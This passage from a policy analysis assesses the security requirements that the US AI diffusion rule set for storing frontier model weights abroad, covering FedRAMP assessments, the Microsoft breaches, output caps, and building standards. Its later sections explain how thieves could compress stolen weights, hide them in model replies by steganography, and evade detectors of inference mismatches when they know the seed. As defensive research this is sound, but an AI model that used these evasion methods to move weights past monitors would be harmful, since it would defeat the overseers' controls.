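The assessor's quality therefore mattered a great deal. The rule accepted only assessors that the FedRAMP office recognized and that had already completed the certification of a FedRAMP High provider. The second condition was a good one because some firms have told FedRAMP that they paid for accreditation solely to sell advice, and the rule would have excluded any of them that had never completed such a certification. The accreditation body, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), also requires assessors to declare any foreign ownership, control or influence, according to ExecutiveGov's *A2LA Updates Requirements for FedRAMP Recognized 3rd Party Assessors*. A firm whose recognition FedRAMP revokes twice can't get accreditation again.

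Even so, the data-center company would have hired and paid its own assessor. FedRAMP uses the same arrangement and defends it as a way to save taxpayers money. As in company audits, an assessor that wants to keep a client has a reason not to be too strict. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider may also take security advice from its assessor during the assessment, unless that is likely to compromise the assessor's objectivity. The advice may well improve security, but it gives the assessor a stake in finding that it worked. In ordinary FedRAMP work, the sponsoring agency can challenge a lenient report. For a foreign facility under the diffusion rule, BIS would have had to do so.

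### BIS audits and the penalty

The rule did let BIS check compliance itself. Under paragraph 11, a validated end user had to monitor its own compliance, tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, and keep records for five years. It had to give BIS those records on request and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities, though the paragraph set no schedule for audits. BIS's expertise is in export controls, so it would probably have needed specialists from elsewhere in the government to inspect a data center's network thoroughly.

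A company that broke the terms could lose its validated status in one country or worldwide, along with chip allocations and export licenses. Losing access to advanced chips could cost a company that builds data centers far more than a security team would, so the penalty would have given managers a strong reason to take the written requirements seriously.

Paragraphs 11 and 19, which contain these audit terms and penalties, applied to validated end users, not to a facility that held weights only under the license exception. Such a facility still needed the yearly attestation, and the diffusion rule extended the export regulations' recordkeeping requirements to transactions under the exception. An exporter that broke the exception's conditions would have violated export law, but BIS would have had to rely on its general enforcement powers, without the specific commitments that a validated end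 user accepted.

The penalty also depended on whether a company had failed to meet a requirement, not on whether the weights had been stolen. BIS might therefore have had no grounds to punish a company that met every requirement and still lost the weights to Chinese intelligence. If the company had neglected a requirement, revocation would have come after the theft. It might have deterred other companies from cutting corners, but it could not have recovered the weights.

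BIS might not have heard quickly about a theft of model weights. Paragraph 16 required companies to report stolen chips to BIS within 30 days, but paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 set no such deadline for stolen weights. FedRAMP High requires incident reports to the proper authorities, but that helps only if the company notices the theft.

### Could a yearly assessment find a patient intruder?

An assessor would probably not find an intruder who was already inside the system, except by luck. The assessor checks whether the controls exist and work as documented, rather than searching for intruders. An intruder who uses a real employee's account may leave every setting as the assessor expects to find it. If the assessor examines a sample of machines, the compromised one may not be in it.

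The timing also favors the intruder. Suppose a group needs 30 days from first entry to theft (an invented figure) and enters on a random day. The chance that the date of the yearly assessment falls within those 30 days is about 8 percent (30 divided by 365). A real assessment lasts longer than a day, which raises the chance somewhat, but the assessor would still have to notice something. An OC5 operation, which can last for years, would overlap with several assessments, but it would have the people and skill to study what assessors examine and avoid it.

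Defenders of FedRAMP would answer that other controls are supposed to catch intruders throughout the year, and the yearly assessment only has to confirm that those controls are running. The baseline requires providers to collect logs, compare them across systems, watch incoming and outgoing traffic, and raise alerts in real time. The added security operations center would have employed people to act on those alerts.

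A skilled team with good logs is one of the few defenses that can catch an attacker who has already beaten the others. But that depends on whether the team would recognize a state hacker, which is harder for an assessor to confirm than the team's existence.

FedRAMP conceded in *What's Changing in 2026* that, for most of those involved, continuous monitoring had "become synonymous with 'vulnerability scans'". The old requirement was for providers to scan operating systems, databases, web applications and other components at least once a month, and for an assessor to perform the scans at least once a year. These scans check for known flaws and bad settings, so they can't find a zero-day.

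Providers also did not have to fix everything the scans found before they could be certified. They could list a weakness in a plan of action with target dates for fixing it. FedRAMP has since abolished these plans, saying that providers mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods. A provider could therefore have an attestation of FedRAMP High along with a list of known, unfixed weaknesses, and an intruder who found the list could use it.

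Penetration tests are better evidence of whether a provider could stop a state attacker, because the testers try to break in. FedRAMP High requires tests by an independent team as well as red-team exercises. If a red team goes unnoticed for weeks, the company learns more about its monitoring than it could from any document. But a typical test involves a few people for a few weeks, while RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people for a year. When the testers fail to get in, the company has learned only that a small team with little time failed. State hackers have breached FedRAMP-authorized providers that had been through these tests.

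AI may improve this part of the process. If a model can break into a simulated company network as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a provider could afford to have one attack its own systems every week. Paragraph 14 did not require weekly attacks, so an assessor could have attested compliance without them.

### How the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed the process

In 2025, while the diffusion rule sat unenforced, FedRAMP began developing FedRAMP 20x, a new route in which providers prove their security largely through automated checks instead of long documents. By September of that year, the program's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million and its staff to 28, after it lost about 50 people, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Under the diffusion rule, BIS relied on FedRAMP's office to decide which assessors to recognize, but the office's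 employees would not have inspected foreign data centers themselves.

FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June 2026 and announced them in *Propelling Change* (2026). The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new applications under its traditional process, Rev5, after June 11, 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. Several terms in paragraph 14 are already out of date. FedRAMP High is now called Class D, an authorization is called a certification, and the "Third-Party Assessment Organization" that had to sign the yearly attestation is called an independent assessment service.

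The more important change is that FedRAMP is removing most of the values it had set for the blanks in the controls, such as the AC-10 session limits, so providers now choose and document their own. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) argues that the fixed values had acted as a ceiling, because providers required to do something every 30 days aimed for that interval even when their commercial service did it daily. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Time for a Change* that providers now largely define and justify their own security methods.

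This may work well for services that sell to the government, because agencies can compare providers and reject the weak ones. It would have worked badly for the diffusion rule, because a foreign data center with no agency customer could have picked undemanding values and hired an assessor to confirm that it met them. Paragraph 14 did not name an edition of FedRAMP High, so it is unclear whether companies could have used the looser version. BIS would have had to clarify this or set its own minimum values.

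The new route could eventually give better assurance than the old one. Under FedRAMP (2026), a provider that seeks Class D through 20x must run at least four automated checks on each of the program's security indicators and supply 18 months of results. These checks would be more likely to catch an intruder who disabled a safeguard between yearly assessments, but no more likely to catch one who left the safeguards alone. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, from September 2026, predicts that the finished requirements will provide more assurance than the current Class D. It also proposes to examine foreign ownership, control and influence. Under the diffusion rule, facilities that used only the license exception could have avoided that examination.

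But none of this was ready when BIS repealed the rule in November 2026. FedRAMP has postponed its Class D pilot to January 2027, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026). The pilot also covers only services that run on somebody else's certified cloud. The diffusion rule was supposed to regulate the buildings, servers and guards of providers that operate their own physical infrastructure, but those providers have to wait for later rules.

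## How have cloud providers with FedRAMP authorization fared against state hackers?

No attacker ever tested the diffusion rule's conditions. The closest substitute for such a test is the record of cloud companies with FedRAMP authorizations, since foreign intelligence services regularly target some of these companies. But FedRAMP authorizes a particular service, not a whole company, and the authorization covers only the systems inside a defined boundary. A provider's office email, test accounts and consumer products are usually outside that boundary, so a break-in there is much weaker evidence against FedRAMP High than a break-in inside it.

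### The stolen signing key

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading customers' messages on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major hacks. The review reports that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government and had been active since about 2000. Google linked the group to a 2009 attack on Google itself and dozens of other companies. That history suggests the attackers were in at least RAND's OC4 class, although nobody outside China knows how many people worked on the operation.

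When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process led to a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw in the software that checked tokens let a consumer key open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

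The hackers used this power selectively, entering the accounts of 22 organizations and 503 related individuals, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department later issued the diffusion rule. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but by the end of the board's review it still did not know how or when the key was stolen.

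The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security operations center had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," that used a log of mailbox access Microsoft sold only with a premium license. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft within a day of the first anomalies. The Commerce Department did not have that log and learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later.

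This episode supports BIS's decision to add a security operations center to the FedRAMP High baseline, because the State Department's security operations team caught hackers who had already beaten the provider's defenses. But that team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail. A team that merely satisfied paragraph 14 might have missed the hackers. A data center that held only its owner's weights would also have had no outside customer to warn it.

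### Was the breached system authorized?

The key came from Microsoft's consumer identity system, but some of the mailboxes were in a government service. The news organization ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the hackers had infiltrated Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. According to ProPublica's earlier reporting, that authorization was for "moderate" impact information. The diffusion rule required authorization at the next level up, High.

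FedRAMP High probably would not have stopped the hackers. The board found that government compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. It recommended changes to FedRAMP and to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog from which both the moderate and high baselines come. It also listed eight safeguards that would each have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, such as replacing keys automatically and checking each token against a record of those the provider had issued. Each safeguard was already in use at one or more major providers.

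The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and it found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It attributed those controls to lessons the other providers had drawn from the 2009 attacks, rather than to FedRAMP. If a company with an inadequate security culture can hold the same kind of authorization as its more careful rivals, a government can't use the authorization to decide which of them to trust with model weights.

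### The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email

The second case began in late November 2023. Microsoft (2024) attributed it to a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers guessed the password of an old test account. Microsoft (2024) explained that the account lacked multi-factor authentication and that an old test application had far more access to the company's corporate systems than it should have. The hackers used this access to read the email of senior leaders and of legal and cybersecurity staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

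Microsoft detected this intrusion itself, on January 12, 2024, and removed the hackers from the email accounts about a day later, according to its securities filing, reprinted in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The hackers had had access for about seven weeks. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It said it had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

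The hackers breached Microsoft's corporate and test systems, but no one has reported that they entered a FedRAMP-authorized service. They got in where multi-factor authentication, a basic control that FedRAMP High requires, was missing. The case is therefore weak evidence against the FedRAMP High baseline and may even count slightly in its favor.

The email theft does show the danger of certifying only the system that holds the valuable data. The stolen emails included correspondence with federal agencies, and some contained passwords or other credentials. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, said the hackers were using such details to access, or try to access, customers' systems. It ordered the affected agencies to reset compromised credentials. A company with controlled weights could have had the same problem. The rule's conditions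 covered the facility that stored the weights, so an assessor might have had no reason to examine the head office's email system, where an engineer could have left a password for the facility.

### The Air Force breach of 2026

The most recent candidate for a third case is much less clear. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported on November 27 that engineers had found an intrusion during an upgrade of Cloud One, which hosts military applications. The Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) said the breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems. According to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026), one source blamed an unidentified software flaw, but nobody had confirmed who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they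 took anything.

Cloud One is the Air Force's own platform, and the public reports do not show whether the flaw was in the Air Force's software or in a commercial service beneath it. It is too early to count the breach as a state attack or as a failure of FedRAMP.

### Engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. These systems held high-impact data, the most sensitive kind below classified. The department required people with access to such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft had the engineers work through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China described the job and sent commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system. No theft is known to have resulted.

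The escorts often could not judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance required and technical skills only preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, escorts received specific training, and it had other safeguards, such as automated code reviews and an internal approval process.

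Chinese law makes it hard for an employee in China to refuse a request from the security services, so the arrangement gave them a possible way in without hacking. Nobody has shown that they used it. It matters more for judging certification that the arrangement lasted so long under official approval. NIST's guidelines already said escorts for maintenance staff should be technically qualified. Microsoft said it had described the escorts in its authorization documents, but former officials told ProPublica they had never heard of them. The security plan Microsoft gave the Defense Department in 2025 did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers, according to a copy obtained by ProPublica.

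Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which served parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Amazon told ProPublica that it did not use staff in China to support federal contracts, and Google and Oracle gave similar answers.

The publicity led to changes within weeks. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems in July 2025 and later for its other government clouds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly warned vendors to put national security ahead of profit, and the department began an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September, according to ProPublica, the department banned staff from adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems. It said the department also required technically qualified escorts and logs of each foreign engineer's country and commands. These rules cover only Defense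 Department systems, so they would not have applied to a commercial data center abroad.

### How closely FedRAMP looked

In a March 2026 investigation, ProPublica examined the approval of GCC High, the version of Microsoft's government cloud meant for high-impact information. It drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the application reached FedRAMP's office that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams that showed where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy but never sent diagrams as detailed as the reviewers wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. A second team tried again in 2024 and got through only two of the many services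 in the package. It found basic problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it. FedRAMP set conditions for continued oversight and warned agencies of unknown risks in an attached report. Less than three weeks later, BIS published a rule that relied on the same FedRAMP baseline.

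The outside assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had not warned of problems in their official work. But according to a former reviewer, both firms told FedRAMP privately that it was difficult or impossible to get what they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and stood by its recommendation of GCC High. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which the firm disagreed with. The diffusion rule would have relied on such assessors without FedRAMP's reviewers to check their work.

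Assessors also depend on the provider's honesty. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had itself reported the matter to the government.

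Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams the program requested. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, said the program had strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. It also said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

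That is a reasonable answer when an agency will decide whether to risk its own data, but it fits the diffusion rule badly because a foreign facility might have had no such agency. ProPublica's investigation of GCC High described a poor review but did not report that hackers had stolen anything from the service, and a system can be well defended even if its owner documents it badly.

### How much the record can show

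These breaches can't be turned into a failure rate, because companies rarely publish the attempts they stop. A handful of known breaches could come from ten serious attempts or from a thousand. Reports on successful attacks do mention some other attempts. Storm-0558 tried and failed to make new tokens after Microsoft revoked the stolen key. Midnight Blizzard increased its password guessing as much as tenfold in February 2024. If either group had failed from the start, the public would probably never have heard about its attempts.

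The public record also omits some successful intrusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers have nothing to fix. The 2023 intrusion might have stayed hidden for much longer if the State Department had not bought the premium log. The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, so the public may learn less about the next case. Both well-documented intrusions involve Microsoft, so it is hard to generalize from them to other providers.

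FedRAMP authorization, at least at the moderate level, did not keep state hackers from reaching data inside an authorized service. No confirmed state theft from inside a FedRAMP High boundary is on record, which is mildly encouraging, but we can't tell from this whether the stricter controls were the reason.

Email is also harder to protect than weights in one important respect, because a mail service has to let huge numbers of people reach their data from anywhere on the internet. The hackers of 2023 got in the same way legitimate users do. An AI model's customers need its answers but never its weights, so a company can restrict access to the weights in ways that would make an email service useless.

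## Would the network and access limits have kept the weights from being copied out?

The Bureau of Industry and Security used this difference between weights and email in paragraph 15 of Supplement 10. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. If a facility limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, thieves who break in need a long time to copy everything, which gives defenders time to notice them.

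### General practices, logs and dedicated machines

Under paragraph 15, a company had to follow all the best practices in "Deploying AI Systems Securely", an information sheet from the National Security Agency (NSA). It also had to take the actions that CISA recommends for each of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals cited in the sheet. BIS turned this advice into a legal condition, but advice is seldom precise enough for anyone to prove that a company ignored it.

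The yearly attestation in paragraph 14 covered only the NIST controls, so no independent assessor had to confirm that a company followed the NSA sheet or had chosen sensible output limits. At a facility that used only the license exception, the company might have been the only one to check.

Companies also had to log how people used their systems, including outside programming interfaces and fine-tuning tools. This was worth requiring because the 2023 email intrusion was discovered through logs. But an intruder who controls a machine may be able to alter the logs it keeps. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for protecting monitoring logs in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network, but Paragraph 15 did not require this.

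The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used or kept data on. This blocks attacks in which a hacker rents space on the victim's cloud server and tries to break into the victim's area from there. RAND's SL3 has nearly the same measure, but it also keeps the company's own less secure software off those devices. Paragraph 15 excluded only other organizations, so a company could have argued that its own poorly maintained tools were allowed to run on the same devices as the weights.

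### The six-month test

The most original part of paragraph 15 dealt with interfaces, the routes by which people or programs use the weights, such as a customer chat service or a researcher's console. For each interface, the company had to decide what rate of output its legitimate purpose required, monitor the output, and cap it at that rate.

Interfaces faced a stricter condition if their permitted data rate was high enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months. They could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a program accepts. The company had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model through its interface.

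A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so an attacker could copy the weights out in that time at about 127 kilobytes a second. Models still perform decently with each parameter rounded to four bits, which cuts the files to a quarter of the size and the required rate to about 32 kilobytes a second.

A busy service easily exceeds both figures. A service that produces a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in under six days. It would therefore have needed the narrow API. Commercial services generally have one already, so the test would have changed little for them.

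The rule set no numerical cap on output rates. The six-month figure determined only which interfaces needed an API. Once an interface had one, the company could set its output rate as high as the business required, and paragraph 15 did not require BIS to approve that rate.

The test also applied to each interface separately. Suppose a company had ten research consoles, each limited to 100 kilobytes a second. Every console would have been below the 127-kilobyte threshold, so none would have needed a narrow API. An intruder who controlled all ten could have taken the 2 terabytes in 23 days. RAND avoids this problem by limiting total output.

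BIS did not say whether to measure the weights at full size or in compressed form. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out the full files would take about 231 days, while a four-bit version would take 58. The phrase "may be extracted" arguably covers any usable copy, including a compressed one, but a company that wanted to give its researchers more freedom would have preferred to measure the weights at full size.

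The most dangerous interface is the one a company uses to copy its own weights. The company has to load its model into each new data center and update it there, and a link that took six months to do so would be useless. Paragraph 15 would have required a narrow, secured API for that link, but no human approval. RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy.

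### How small a stolen copy can be

Thieves can accept a damaged copy of the weights if they can repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far such thieves could compress large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently, and it usually shrinks the weights at most fourfold. Thieves can shrink them much further and then retrain the copy for far less than the original training cost.

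Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much data as its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits, but it received much less retraining. They suggested that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked. It is therefore uncertain whether a frontier model would still work well after such compression.

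If a copy compressed to one bit per parameter would still be useful, the six-month test was far too lenient. The trillion-parameter model would then be 125 gigabytes, and an attacker could copy it out through a console limited to 100 kilobytes a second in about two weeks. RAND warned in 2024 that companies should assume four-bit weights when they set limits. It also recommended a large safety margin, assuming that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller than the original.

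### Limits that an intruder can switch off

A limit set in software works only while the defenders control the computer that enforces it. An intruder with administrator rights on that computer can raise the limit and falsify the monitoring so that traffic looks normal. State hackers with a stock of zero-days can expect to gain such rights on some machines, so this is probably paragraph 15's most serious weakness against an OC4 operation.

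BIS required limits that left an interface "unable to exceed" its permitted rate. On a strict reading, that excludes any limit the server itself could lift. But the requirement did not specify where the limit had to be enforced, so a company could have claimed that a setting on the server complied.

At SL4, RAND would put the limit in hardware. If every connection out of the protected machines is a cable with a fixed maximum data rate, no command can raise that rate. Traffic must also pass through very simple equipment that cannot run arbitrary programs and accepts only requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. To get past this, attackers have to find a flaw in a small device or tamper with it in person, which takes a different kind of operation than hacking in remotely.

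RAND's example of a limit on total output is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though RAND calls for more research on the number. For the 2-terabyte model, this limit averages 3.2 kilobytes a second, a fortieth of the rate that triggers paragraph 15's API requirement.

Such a limit would be hard on a commercial service. It allows about 800 tokens a second, so a service that produces a million tokens a second would have to spread its work over more than 1,200 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. Attackers who got into all the groups could copy a small piece of the weights from each and get the whole set out as quickly as before. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports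 the skeptics' concern about legitimate use, at least for the busiest services.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

Even a perfectly enforced limit has to let the model's replies through. An intruder who controls the server can hide data in them by choosing between words that would all look natural, a technique called steganography. Customers notice nothing, and the intruder's accomplices collect the data through their own accounts. The monitoring in paragraph 15 would probably have missed this, because hidden data doesn't raise the output rate.

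Brown and colleagues used rough assumptions to estimate how long such a theft would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the service has 100 million daily users, that the thieves control 0.2 percent of them, and that a tenth of each reply can carry hidden data. Using text alone, copying the full files would take about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and a copy 32 times smaller would take 188 days. If the average user also receives one image a day, the full files would take 118 days and the smaller copy less than four.

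The outcome also depends on how likely the defenders are to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, thieves who need 188 days succeed about 83 percent of the time (0.999^188). At 1 percent a day, they succeed only about 15 percent of the time. Even a small rise in the daily chance of detection could thus make a large difference to a slow theft.

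*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that does not rely on the compromised server. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the reply to carry data.

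On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check reduced the information that attackers could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent. At that rate, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take an estimated 200 days or more, instead of about one day. Attackers would also have to deceive or take over the second server to avoid the check, which makes it a much stronger defense than a limit on the first server.

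But honest servers also produce mismatches, because tiny numerical differences between machines can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest replies, depending on the model. They built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many replies, and they capped its chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent.

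In simulations on four models, the monitor caught every attack by intruders who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed could imitate the innocent mismatches, and the monitor missed some of their attacks over 250 replies. On one model it caught none of these attacks, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. A busy service sends 250 replies very quickly, so a longer test might have caught more.

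At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would leak about 3.8 kilobytes a second. Copying out the four-bit version of the trillion-parameter model would take more than four years, even if the thieves received every reply. If they controlled 0.2 percent of the accounts, it would take about 500 times as long. A monitor like this could make replies nearly useless for stealing a large model, but as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues pointed out, it can't stop the theft of small secrets. A 256-bit decryption key would fit into fewer than 10,000 tokens.

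BIS could hardly have required such a monitor in January 2025, before the research existed. But it could have required companies to use a separate machine to check replies for hidden data by the best available method.

Another defense from Brown and colleagues helps only after a theft. They embedded a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was made. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary retraining, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. Investigators could use it to identify which data center had leaked the weights, but only if they obtained the stolen copy, which they could not do if an intelligence service ran the model in secret.

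### What RAND's levels add

The table compares the specific clauses of paragraph 15 with RAND's main measures for storage, access and interfaces. The NSA sheet and the CISA goals also applied, so a conscientious company might have done more than the third column shows.

| RAND's measure | Level | Specific clause in paragraph 15 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow public interface that returns only the model's output | SL3 | Narrow, secured API if the weights could leave within six months | Matches for busy services |
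| Machines for weights that run no less secure software | SL3 | Machines that no other organization uses | Weaker |
| Copy-resistant access for all staff who work with the weights | SL3 | Narrow API only if the weights could leave within six months | Weaker |
| Limit on total output for staff who run their own code on the weights, such as 1 percent of the weights' size a year | SL3 | Limit for each interface, at a rate the company chooses | Weaker |
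| Approval by several people for each full copy, and by at least two for changes to sensitive code | SL3 | None | Missing |
| Caps of 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access | SL3 | None | Missing |
| Hardware limit on all output, such as 5 percent of the weights' size a year | SL4 | Limit on output, in hardware or software | Weaker |
| Simple hardware at every outside connection | SL4 | None | Missing |
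| Confidential computing, when available | SL4 | None | Missing |
| Fully isolated network, or special tamperproof devices | SL5 | None | Missing |

Confidential computing may be the most important omission. Encrypting stored weights protects them if a disk is stolen, but a chip normally works with decrypted weights, so an intruder on a running server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in an isolated part of the hardware that the rest of the server cannot read. In RAND's version, the decryption key never leaves that part, which runs only audited code and outputs only replies. An intruder who controls the rest of the server finds only encrypted weights, and so cannot smuggle out usable ones by hiding them in the replies.

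RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not yet ready for production use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. BIS therefore had a good reason not to require it immediately, but it could have used RAND's wording and required it "when available".

Capping the number of employees with access matters because an attacker could bribe, deceive or impersonate any of them. RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Paragraph 14 required role-based access control but didn't limit the number of people, so a company could have given hundreds of people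 access.

RAND's suggested limits could also let attackers copy out a whole model. They would allow at most 50 researcher accounts, each with a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte. Attackers who took over all 50 could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, more than the entire four-bit version of the trillion-parameter model.

With two-person approval, no single stolen account or corrupt employee can change the code that guards the weights. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that attackers who control several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The delay has few drawbacks beyond some lost time, and BIS could have added it to paragraph 15 in one sentence.

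It is much harder to run a business on an isolated network. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the network, and several people must approve every transfer. At that rate, the 2-terabyte files would take 40 months to leave and the four-bit version would take ten months, but a copy at one bit per parameter would take only about ten weeks. For models that serve customers, RAND recommends tamperproof devices that hold the weights and can never output them, though it knew of no existing product that did this. In 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether companies could run models for customers at all at SL5. BIS had allowed weights abroad so that US companies could serve foreign customers well, so a facility that could not serve them would have had little reason to hold the weights.

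## Would the building and hardware requirements have stopped an intelligence service?

A spy who can reach a server in person doesn't have to get past the network limits in paragraph 15. The spy can remove a drive or leave a hidden device behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this danger in paragraph 14, which added five conditions to the FedRAMP High baseline:

- The company had procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips".
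- It had software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering.
- The server core areas had no windows.
- Either guards patrolled at all hours or a perimeter system detected intruders, with a 15-minute response time.
- The building complied with three subsections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, the Pentagon's construction standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

The condition on guards let companies choose between patrols and sensors, and it is unclear whether the 15-minute response time applied to both. A company that chose patrols could have argued that it had no response time to meet, and BIS did not say how often a patrol had to pass. As with paragraph 15, no independent assessor had to check these conditions, although the NIST controls did include guards at entrances and tests of the building's entry controls.

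### The Pentagon standard

In the standard, the Department of Defense (DoD) tells architects and engineers how to build a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room approved for secrets from intelligence sources. Much of the standard restates the rules in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the intelligence agencies' specification for these rooms.

BIS cited the standard without a date. WBDG's *UFC 4-010-05*, an official index of building criteria, lists a 2023 edition as active and a 2013 edition as superseded. BIS must have meant the 2023 edition, because all three section numbers in paragraph 14 appear in DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), while none are in the contents pages of DoD's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities Planning, Design, and Construction* (2013).

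Section 3-4.4.1, on walls, requires very little. It refers to drawings of suggested walls in the intelligence specification, which builders may vary if the walls still meet the security standards. The simplest has three layers of plasterboard on studs, mainly to keep conversations from being overheard. The stronger ones add steel mesh or half-inch plywood. BIS did not cite the parts of the standard that determine which wall a room needs, so a company with plasterboard around its servers could have claimed to comply.

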